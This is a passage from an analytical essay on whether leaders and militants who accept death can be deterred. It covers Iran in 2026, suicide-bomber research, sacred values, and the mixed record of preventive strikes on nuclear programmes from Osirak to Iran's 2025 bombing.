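Domestic pressure may also make compromise harder. Salem reports in *Iran’s hardliners warn of a ‘coup’ as US truce comes under pressure* (2026) that mourners at Khamenei's funeral chanted "death to the compromiser" at President Masoud Pezeshkian. Bar argued that a religious leader who has to speak for God without having had a revelation may take more risks than he privately wants to. A new supreme leader whose father died as a martyr is in a similar position.

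The evidence therefore suggests that Iran's rulers accept heavy losses and, since early 2026, great risks to themselves. Under the earlier classification, they look more like cornered leaders than fanatics who want to die. A promise to leave them alive and in power might restrain them more than another threat if they believed it, but they would have little reason to after the events of 2026.

### Nuclear-armed regimes facing overthrow

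None of these cases involves a leader who controls nuclear weapons and is certain that his enemies are about to remove him, which is the case that matters most.

| Leader | Weapons of mass destruction he controlled | Was he facing overthrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler, 1945 | nerve agents, which he did not use | yes |
| Castro, 1962 | none | he expected it |
| Mao, 1969 | a few nuclear weapons | no, though he feared a Soviet attack |
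| Saddam Hussein, 1991 | chemical and biological weapons, which he did not use | no, the coalition stopped short of Baghdad |
| Saddam Hussein, 2003 | none | yes |
| Kim Jong Un | nuclear weapons | not so far |
| Iran's leaders, 2026 | no nuclear weapons | yes |

No dictator facing his own destruction has had nuclear weapons. Hitler comes closest, but his nerve agents could not have destroyed his enemies. Narang and Sagan list the absence of such a crisis among the main reasons nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. This absence is partly a result of deterrence, since governments are reluctant to corner a leader who has a bomb. It also leaves little historical evidence of what such a leader would do if cornered.

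A rough calculation shows how little the historical record can establish about whether regimes would accept their own destruction. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz count about 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010. If none of them knowingly chose its own destruction, and each had an equal and independent chance of doing so, the rate is probably below about 1 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). But most of them never had both the weapons and the occasion. If only five did, the absence of cases would be compatible with a rate as high as 45 per cent.

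### Personalist dictatorships and war

Statistics on ordinary conflicts cover many more cases. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks studied which authoritarian governments started military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She classified them by whether other members of the elite could punish or remove the leader, and whether that elite was civilian or military. Civilian regimes with a constrained leader, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, started disputes about as rarely as democracies did. Personalist dictatorships and military juntas started significantly more.

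Revolutionary governments also have a reputation for aggression. In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, Colgan and Weeks (2015) found that much of this aggression comes from revolutions that produce a personalist dictator. Revolutionary regimes in which other people could restrain the leader were less warlike. This suggests that a government's institutions may be a better guide to its behaviour than how radical its ideology sounds.

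But starting a dispute is very different from accepting destruction. The data include threats and shows of force, and most of the disputes never became wars. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks found that personalist rulers often stay in office after a defeat, so some may start fights because losing does them little harm. Others misjudge the odds. Morgan notes that Saddam wrongly believed that he could easily defeat Iran and that he could seize Kuwait without a serious reaction, and suggests that power had cut him off from reality.

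Personalist rulers are also especially interested in nuclear weapons. According to Narang and Sagan, they are the only kind of autocrat to have tried to develop nuclear weapons after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The lack of restraint that makes them willing to cheat also tends to leave them with weak bureaucracies. Such bureaucracies are bad at running large scientific projects, although North Korea still succeeded in building nuclear weapons.

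### Would subordinates carry out a suicidal order?

A ruler who is ready to die usually needs other people to carry out his orders. Larison's argument that Iranian officials would stop a suicidal attack depends on them refusing such orders, as Speer and many local German officials did in 1945. The German officials had weeks to evade Hitler's order, and they expected to go on living in the places he wanted to destroy.

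Soldiers have often obeyed orders that were likely to kill them. About half of Germany's military deaths in the Second World War came in the last ten months, when defeat was increasingly obvious. In April 1945 the Japanese navy sent the battleship *Yamato* to Okinawa without expecting it to return. The fleet's commander, Seiichi Itō, objected to the plan but carried it out, and about 3,000 of the ship's crew died. These men could hope that their deaths would protect their families or their country. An order that would lead to the destruction of both is harder to justify, but the people receiving it might not know it would do that, because their superiors could tell them that the enemy had already fired.

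Dictators can also choose officers for their loyalty and punish any who hesitate. Whether an order is carried out depends heavily on how many people must obey it. If it must pass through five officers in turn, and each has a 70 per cent chance of obeying, it has a 17 per cent chance of getting through. If ten missile crews can each fire on their own, and each has a 20 per cent chance of obeying, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one fires. Both figures are only illustrations, because real officers influence one another.

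Iran had prepared its forces to fight under decentralised command, and they continued to launch missiles and drones in 2026 after strikes had killed many of their leaders. Those weapons were conventional, and the enemy was already attacking. A nuclear-armed regime that gave local commanders the same freedom would make its retaliation more reliable, but any of them could then start a nuclear war by mistake.

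## What restrains attackers who are willing to die?

Suicide bombers accept death before they set out, so a threat to kill them does not deter them. Researchers have studied them more closely than any other people who do not value their own survival, and some of the best measurements come from the second Palestinian uprising. Between September 2000 and August 2005, suicide attacks on Israeli targets killed 515 people. The bombers are poor models for a head of state because they commanded nobody and were sent by others, but their behaviour can show whether anything besides fear of death restrains a person who is ready to die.

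### Demolishing family homes

A bomber may still care what happens to his parents after his death. In October 2001 the Israeli army resumed demolishing the homes of suicide bombers and of people it accused of helping with attacks, to deter others. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) tested whether this worked by matching records of 628 punitive demolitions from the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem with security service records of where 150 suicide attackers had lived.

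Districts with more violence had both more bombers and more demolitions, so comparing districts with each other would make demolitions appear to increase bombings. The three economists compared each district with itself over time and adjusted for yearly changes in violence across all 16 districts. Each extra punitive demolition was followed by about 6 per cent fewer suicide attackers from that district in the next month. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two demolitions, was followed by 11.7 per cent fewer.

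The effect faded over the following months and did not reach neighbouring districts. That is odd if potential bombers were weighing the risk to their families, because the army applied the policy everywhere. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that the bombers were short-sighted, or that walking past a ruined house every day humiliated people into inaction. Israeli officials also said some families had contacted the army to stop a relative and save their home, so the threat may have influenced the parents rather than the bomber.

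The effect was also small in absolute terms. The average district produced about 0.15 suicide attackers a month. At that rate, preventing one attacker from setting out the next month would take about 114 demolitions, and more than 700 people would lose their homes. In a district with five times the average rate, the figures would be about 23 demolitions and 150 people.

The army also demolished houses because of their location, such as along the Egyptian border or overlooking a road that settlers used. An increase of about eight of these "precautionary" demolitions in a district was associated with 48.7 per cent more suicide attackers from that district. This evidence is weaker because it covers less than two years, and the result is statistically significant only when the analysis is by district and excludes Rafah, where the army demolished hundreds of houses in 2004.

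Opinion polls fit the same pattern. *When Deterrence Backfires* (Freedman and Klor, 2022) used 25 polls of about 1,200 Palestinians each. Political opinions became more radical after precautionary demolitions but not after punitive ones, and more attacks followed in the districts where opinions became more radical. The study uses the same demolition records, so its support is not fully independent. In a 2021 interview, *Do Israeli Policies Deter Violence?*, Klor called the evidence on demolitions and retaliation mixed.

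Sources disagree about why the Israeli army suspended punitive demolitions in 2005. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that internal studies had found them ineffective. But Udi Shani, the general who led the review, told The New Republic that nobody had made such a finding, and that his committee opposed the policy for several reasons, including moral concerns and public relations.

The moral objection is that the policy makes people homeless for something a relative did. Benmelech and colleagues call punitive demolitions "selective" because they target known offenders, but a suicide bomber is already dead, and his family loses the house. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids punishing people for offences they did not personally commit. It also forbids an occupying power from destroying property unless military operations make this absolutely necessary. Israel relied on that exception, and its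 Supreme Court repeatedly declined to interfere. The exception seems to fit a house that shelters a sniper better than one the army destroys to influence other people.

### Offers of money and symbolic concessions

If threats have little effect, a government might offer incentives to make peace more attractive. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people react to such offers when the dispute involves a sacred value, something they refuse to trade for any material gain. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two armed Islamist movements.

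Everyone opposed the compromises in question, but only some treated the issue as sacred. Among settlers, 46 per cent said it was never permissible to give up part of the "Land of Israel", however great the benefit. The researchers gave each person, at random, one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal:

| Version | Example for settlers | Example for students |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise alone | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel |
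| With a material offer | the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel also pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years |
| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return | Israel also recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |

The material offer made people without a sacred value less hostile to the deal, but it made those with one angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. It also backfired in some versions where the extra offer was a life free from war and terrorism. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as finding the same reaction over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which was not originally a religious issue.

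Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among refugees with a sacred value, the odds of saying they would feel joy at a suicide attack fell by almost half. Among settlers with a sacred value, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters, though the drop in their average support narrowly missed statistical significance. The settlers' deal already ruled out absorbing any refugees, so the Palestinian concession gave Israel nothing material. The concessions also didn't make people more confident that the deal would work.

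The people surveyed reported their reactions to hypothetical deals, and very few of them would ever have become bombers. Ginges and colleagues conclude that raising either the costs or the benefits of an action can backfire, but their experiments varied only the benefits, so they don't establish that threats provoke people with sacred values.

Some leaders seem to think the same way. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman, Ghazi Hamad, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008), interviewed leaders as well as the public and looked for ways to redescribe a sacred value so that compromise does not betray it. An apology like the one Hamad described costs little money, but a leader who makes one may lose support at home because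 his followers have sacred values too.

### Devoted actors

Atran and his colleagues later used the term "devoted actor" for someone who holds a sacred value and feels completely at one with the group that shares it. In a 2016 essay on the Library of Social Science website, Atran argued that such values inspire effort regardless of the likely outcome.

Ángel Gómez, Atran and others tested the idea in a 2017 study of fighters facing ISIS in Iraq, along with online surveys in Spain. The most committed fighters thought an army's spiritual strength mattered more than its weapons, and they said they would put their sacred values ahead of their own families. If they meant that, a threat to demolish the family home would deter only less committed people, which could be one reason demolitions had only a small effect.

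Devoted actors can still respond to people they respect. In 2019 Nafees Hamid, Clara Pretus and colleagues reported on 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group associated with al-Qaeda. The men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various causes. When the researchers told them that their peers were less willing, the men lowered their own ratings. The sample was small and nobody had to act on his answer, but the result suggests that peers may influence a bomber more than his enemies do.

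### The people around the bomber

A large attack also needs people who do not intend to die. Trager and Zagorcheva argue in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that governments gave up on deterrence too quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they thought only about the bomber in his last moments. Terrorist networks also include financiers, planners, recruiters and hosts, many of whom have money, homes or positions to lose. States that support terrorists have territory that an enemy can attack.

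Preparing an attack can take years, and threats may work better near the beginning, because even someone ready to die may not want to spend years on a plot that will probably fail. Suppose a supporter values a successful attack at 100 and would lose 60 if the police caught him. When he first considers joining, the chance of success may be only 10 per cent, so his expected gain is 10. A 20 per cent risk of capture is then enough to deter him, because his expected loss is 12. If the chance of success has risen to 80 per cent by the day before the attack, his expected gain is 80, and even certain capture would not stop him.

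Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a rebel group in the southern Philippines that wanted autonomy for Muslims. It had let foreign jihadists train in its camps, which intelligence officials said it did at Osama bin Laden's request. After 2001 the United States threatened to list the group as a terrorist organisation and to withhold $30 million in aid from its region, while the Philippine government continued peace talks. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and its Southeast Asian ally Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence for operations against other militants.

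In the same region, 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers attacked another group, Abu Sayyaf, in 2002. They killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the group moved to another island. The comparison favours coercion over force, although Abu Sayyaf was mainly interested in ransom money and might not have kept a bargain. The MILF could be deterred even though the militants it sheltered could not, because it had local aims that Washington could tolerate and had rejected the Taliban's call for holy war against the United States.

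Trager and Zagorcheva accept that their argument does not apply to some members of al-Qaeda, because those members will run any risk and want nothing the United States could concede. Such a group may also go quiet to prepare a larger attack, so deterrence can seem to be working when it is not.

Another of their examples was a 1996 agreement in which the Lebanese movement Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel. They judged that the agreement had generally limited the conflict. The example looked less convincing a few months after their article appeared, when Hezbollah raided across the border and a war began.

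Critics also doubt that financiers are essential. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the September 2001 attacks cost between $400,000 and $500,000, which a determined group could raise from a few donors. Fisher (2007) argues in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* that effective threats against terrorist networks would require a brutality that Americans would not accept. Knopf (2010) writes in *Terrorism and the Fourth Wave in Deterrence Research* that scholars disagree most about threatening the societies that terrorists claim to represent, and that much of the field still needs empirical testing.

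Threatening the members of a network who want to live is a partial solution. It can make large attacks harder to organise, but it does little against a small group that funds itself and has no foreign sponsor.

### Denial and its side effects

Denial doesn't require the attacker to fear anything. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, distinguishes between preventing particular actions, strengthening defences and limiting the damage from a successful attack. All three lower G, the attacker's expected gain. If he believes that heaven rewards a sincere attempt, G may stay high even when he expects to fail, but a locked cockpit door will still keep him out.

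The usual drawback of defending targets is that attackers look for easier ones. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were less protected than embassies in the Middle East. Trager and Zagorcheva regard this diversion as a partial success, since the bombers might otherwise have hit something more valuable.

A more serious side effect of missile defence is that it can frighten a rival who was already deterred. Suppose the rival has 100 nuclear missiles, and another country could destroy 90 of them in a surprise attack. Without a defence, the remaining ten would still reach that country's cities. With a defence that stops 80 per cent of incoming missiles, only two would get through, and the country might decide that it could survive this. If it waited and the rival fired all 100, 20 would get through, so the defence works best for a government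 that strikes first.

The country with the missiles can see this too. It may plan to fire at the first warning, or build more missiles. It would now need 500 to get ten through after a surprise attack. Trager and Zagorcheva argue more generally that extra military power can make a promise not to attack harder to believe.

If a reckless leader fired five missiles, the same defence would let one through on average and would have about a 33 per cent chance of stopping all five. A small system is less alarming to a large rival, but the rival may suspect that it will grow. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that had limited missile defences, saying it needed protection against terrorists and hostile regimes. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons as a response to that decision.

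### Threatening what the adversary values

"Tailored deterrence" means fitting a threat to a particular adversary, an idea the US Defense Department adopted in its 2006 defence review. A threat against someone who does not mind dying might target his reputation, his followers, his territory or the success of his cause. Sin describes an indirect version in which the United States tells Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for what Hezbollah does. This works only if Iran can restrain Hezbollah and has something left to lose.

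An adversary can also care about his legitimacy. In 2007 Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, whose religious writings al-Qaeda had long used, published a book condemning its methods. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, answered with a book of about 200 pages. He evidently cared what other jihadists thought. But al-Sharif was easy to dismiss because he was writing from an Egyptian prison, and al-Qaeda continued its attacks.

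A tailored threat works only if the government knows what the adversary values, can harm what he values, and will spare it if he complies. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front's (MILF) hopes of autonomy met all three conditions. But releasing captured militants gives a government little leverage over a group, because it cannot easily reverse the release.

Finding out what an adversary values takes detailed intelligence, and mistakes can do harm. In Benmelech and colleagues' data, curfews, which punished whole districts, were associated with more suicide attacks. Some adversaries value only other people, such as their children, and the objections to demolishing homes apply even more strongly to threatening those people.

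### Reassurance

Reassurance means convincing an adversary that he will be safe if he holds back. It is most useful with a cornered leader. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, which gave Khrushchev something to show for retreating. For people with sacred values, acknowledging their claims may matter more than promising them safety.

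An insincere adversary can exploit the promise, as Hitler did with his naval agreement. Other groups may demand the same concessions, and a government may have to give up military options it would want if the reassurance failed. Reassurance also does not help with someone who wants general destruction.

### Keeping weapons out of reach

Denying an adversary a devastating weapon makes him less dangerous, whatever he values. Denial works best for nuclear weapons, because they need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make and mostly under government control. States can guard their stocks or get rid of them, and a threat of retaliation can discourage a government from giving any away. These controls require intrusive inspection, cooperation with rivals and limits on civilian research. Chemical and biological weapons are harder to control because many of the materials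 have ordinary uses. If controls fail, a government may consider a preventive attack.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much can depend on an attacker's lack of skill. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a catastrophic war that his followers would survive, and taught that killing people could benefit their souls. The cult had around 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists. It raised its own money and had no state sponsor that others could threaten. The police knew little about its weapons programme for years, so they could not have made a specific threat even if Asahara had been willing to listen.

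From 1990 the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with them. Its anthrax came from a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. In 1994 it killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin. It also built a plant meant to make tens of tonnes of sarin, but never got it working properly.

In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound. Although the death penalty had not deterred the cult's leaders, fear of discovery led them to destroy most of their stock. But in March, when they expected a police raid, they hurriedly made an impure batch and released it on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. With purer sarin and a better way of spreading it, the cult could have killed many more.

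The men who released the sarin planned to survive. They had antidotes, and drivers were waiting for them. Asahara already expected the police to arrest him, so the threat of arrest could no longer restrain him. In 2018 Japan hanged him and 12 of his followers.

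## How well has destroying weapons facilities in advance worked?

Governments have considered preventive attacks on nuclear facilities much more often than they have carried them out. Most of the attacks they carried out did little lasting damage, and the best-known one probably made the country it targeted more determined to get a bomb.

### Attacks that governments decided against

In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued that while the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, it should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and threaten war if Stalin refused. He expected Stalin to give way. After years of denying that he had favoured preventive war, he admitted in a 1959 television interview that he had been willing to go to war if the threat failed.

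President Truman's government never adopted the idea of preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1948 the United States had only about fifty atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. In April 1950, Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in the strategy paper NSC-68, because they doubted it would force a surrender and thought many Americans would find it repugnant.

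The Soviet Union later took serious risks over Berlin and Cuba, and some historians think the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. It never used a nuclear weapon in war, but that does not prove the danger was small. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting from 1949 to 1991 without one would still have been about two in three.

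China caused the same worry in the early 1960s. President Kennedy feared that its type of regime and its ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb, as Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) note in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. His government considered using small nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs, among other options, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting together. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

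The Americans feared a wider war, and a State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change much. A raid might also have hit the wrong place. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to contain plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou, but China made it from uranium enriched at Lanzhou, in a plant the analysts didn't think was ready.

China has kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept its arsenal small. However, American officials concluded that China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, and a Pakistani smuggling network later sold that design to Libya. The harm came from China helping other countries build weapons rather than from the Chinese attack Washington had worried about.

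Fuhrmann describes several other plans that governments dropped:

| Target | Who considered attacking | What helped to stop it | What the target did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | the United States would not help | built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India, with Israel | fear of international condemnation | tested bombs in 1998 |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | a negotiated freeze, and the likely cost of a war | tested a bomb in 2006 |

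None of these states has used a nuclear weapon, but two of them still have one, and North Korea's arsenal is growing.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, in less than two minutes. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later estimated that the strike delayed Iraq's weapons programme by up to 15 years. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argued that it did not substantially delay the programme.

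His first reason was that the reactor was bad at making plutonium. A bomb needs at least 5 kg. The CIA thought the reactor could produce about 1 kg a year, the Iraqis 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between seven and a half months and five years to make enough for a bomb, and would have had to do it unnoticed. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. If the French had caught Iraq cheating, they could have stopped supplying fuel.

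Roger Richter, who had worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was less confident. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for several months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid on the reactor. Critics also pointed out that a wartime blackout could make surveillance cameras useless. Reiter answered that French staff had stayed during the 1980 episode and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

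The raid's effect on Saddam's intentions matters more. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Her article, as quoted by USC Dornsife, describes Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized". Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

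The bombing may also have made the scientists more committed. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whom TRT World quotes, argued that many had been reluctant until it angered them, and that their commitment was worth more to Saddam than the reactor.

Some of this growth might have happened anyway. Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988, and as early as 1975 Saddam had publicly called the purchase of the reactor a step towards an Arab atomic weapon. The Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Iraq had no weapons programme before the raid. But Hamza's reliability is disputed, and Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected, called him a "professional liar".

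Jeremy Tamsett made what Reiter considers the best defence of the raid. He pointed out that Iraq had to give up on plutonium and learn to enrich uranium, which was harder, and that it still had no bomb by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was slower and calls the raid's effects mixed. Reiter replied that Iraq was making progress. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and Jafar expected to have 1,000 by 1993 or 1994. Betts (2006), in *The Osirak Fallacy*, also saw no evidence of delay and thought the attack might have sped up Iraq's programme.

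Iraq then invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Coalition aircraft missed several nuclear sites because nobody outside Iraq knew about them. The UN inspectors who arrived afterwards were surprised by how far the programme had got, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. HuffPost credits these inspectors, who had orders to destroy what they found, with stopping Saddam from getting a bomb.

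Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor seems to have closed off a slow, foreign-monitored route to a nuclear weapon, which Iraq replaced with a larger, hidden program. Israel could not have known then that Saddam would invade Kuwait before building a weapon.

### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that North Korea had helped build at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The reactor had not started operating. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. In his memoir Bush wrote that the US Air Force could have destroyed the target easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would have caused "severe blowback". Few leaders condemned Israel when it acted alone.

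Syria did not retaliate. It denied that the building was a reactor, and Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, so President Bashar al-Assad was under less pressure to respond. He had the ruins bulldozed, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. In 2014 ISIS seized much of the surrounding province, so it could have captured a working reactor. The raid is the clearest success on record, though it may not be the only reason Syria didn't rebuild. Syria relied on North Korean help, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

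### Stuxnet

Sabotage can damage a programme without an open attack. Stuxnet was a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It infected the control systems at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

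Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disagreed in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), because Iran's output of enriched uranium grew over the same period. She thought the worm might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant. Once security companies had identified the worm in 2010, Iran could remove it, so the attackers could not use the same method again.

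For a while, an agreement limited Iran's nuclear program more than destroying its facilities had. In 2015 Iran promised to remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and ship out nearly all its enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to much higher levels.

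### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow and Natanz and firing cruise missiles at Isfahan. Trump announced "total obliteration". The first assessments by intelligence agencies and inspectors were more cautious, and *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares them. Later assessments appear in the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

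| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked, low confidence) | a setback of months, with some centrifuges intact |
| June 2025 | Israeli intelligence | major damage; the enriched uranium is buried under Isfahan and Fordow |
| June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | centrifuges at the three sites very probably destroyed; Iran may have moved its uranium |
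| Summer 2025 | US intelligence agencies | Iran would need 9 to 12 months to build a bomb, up from 3 to 6 before the attack |
| May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | still 9 to 12 months |
| November 2026 | IAEA | no access to the bombed sites, and no way to verify the uranium |

American estimates suggest that the bombing added about six months to the time Iran needed to build a weapon, with each estimate measured from the date it was made. If Iran still needed 9 to 12 months in May 2026, it had made no measurable progress in the ten months since the attack, and the total delay was already longer than six months. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the delay came from the damage and how much from fear of being bombed again.

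The 2026 war did not change the estimate. American forces mainly targeted conventional weapons and Iran's leadership, although Israel hit some nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing plant. The White House maintained that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's facilities and that the new war had destroyed the military industry protecting them. David Albright, a former inspector, thought Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made an Iranian bomb less certain to work.

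The main uncertainty is what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. On 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent normally used in weapons. The IAEA believes this would be enough for about ten bombs. Even if bombing had destroyed nine tenths of it, enough for about one bomb would remain. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is.

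CSIS calculated that if Iran can still reach its uranium and has spare centrifuges in storage, it might produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in one to three months. Without the uranium, it would need at least six to twelve months. Building the weapon would take additional time.

Inspectors may also have missed an enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about a new site at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

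Iran says it cannot discuss new inspections while Trump threatens further attacks. At the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

The next target may be Pickaxe Mountain, a site near Natanz about 100 metres underground. Israel believes Iran has stored part of its enriched uranium and some advanced centrifuges there (Yeung 2026, *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*). The United States did not attack it in either war, though Trump said that doing so could take "an hour" (Cook 2026, *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*). The Pentagon seems less sure, since by September it was hurrying to test bombs that might go deeper than those it dropped in 2025 (Al-Monitor 2026, *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options*).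 In late November Trump named the mountain as the target if the United States struck again, but said Iran could still make a deal (The Jerusalem Post, *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*).

### What leads to an attack, and how often it works

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen actual attacks on such facilities or materials since 1941. Most happened during ongoing wars. As of 2012, the only two peacetime raids were Israel's on Osirak and al-Kibar.

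Attacks were most likely when the attacker felt highly threatened. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) found that a history of violent conflict between the two states strongly predicted attacks, and Fox and colleagues reproduced that result in 2020 from the paper's data and code. Israel never bombed Algeria's reactors, for example, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. States were also more likely to consider attacking dictatorships, and no democracy without nuclear weapons has suffered a strike.

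In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

The statistics did not support the idea that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers. But in individual cases, India worried about condemnation, and the United States worried about war with China and North Korea. Such fears can stop a particular plan without producing a general pattern, especially when there are so few cases.

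The main attacks had very different results:

| Attack | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|
| Allies on a heavy-water plant in Norway that supplied Germany, 1942–44 | the first raid failed; later ones cut production and sank a shipment |
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | minor damage |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | reactor destroyed, but a larger secret programme followed |
| Iraq on Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr, from 1984 | repeated damage to a civilian plant |
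| US-led coalition on Iraq, 1991 | heavy damage, but some sites escaped |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | reactor destroyed and apparently never rebuilt |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | enrichment plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |

Only the Syrian case is a clear and lasting success. Reiter, writing before the Syrian attack, considered Osirak the most successful attack on record but thought even its success was doubtful. Fuhrmann and Kreps were a little more positive and found that some attacks had delayed programmes. Governments presumably attack when they expect to succeed, so the record may make bombing look more effective than it would be against a typical programme.

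### Conditions for success

A raid is most likely to succeed when the target country has few sites and the attacker knows where they are. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility. Fuhrmann listed six in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy. If a strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each site, and the chances are independent, it has only a 53 per cent chance of destroying all six, and it would miss any site the attacker had not found.

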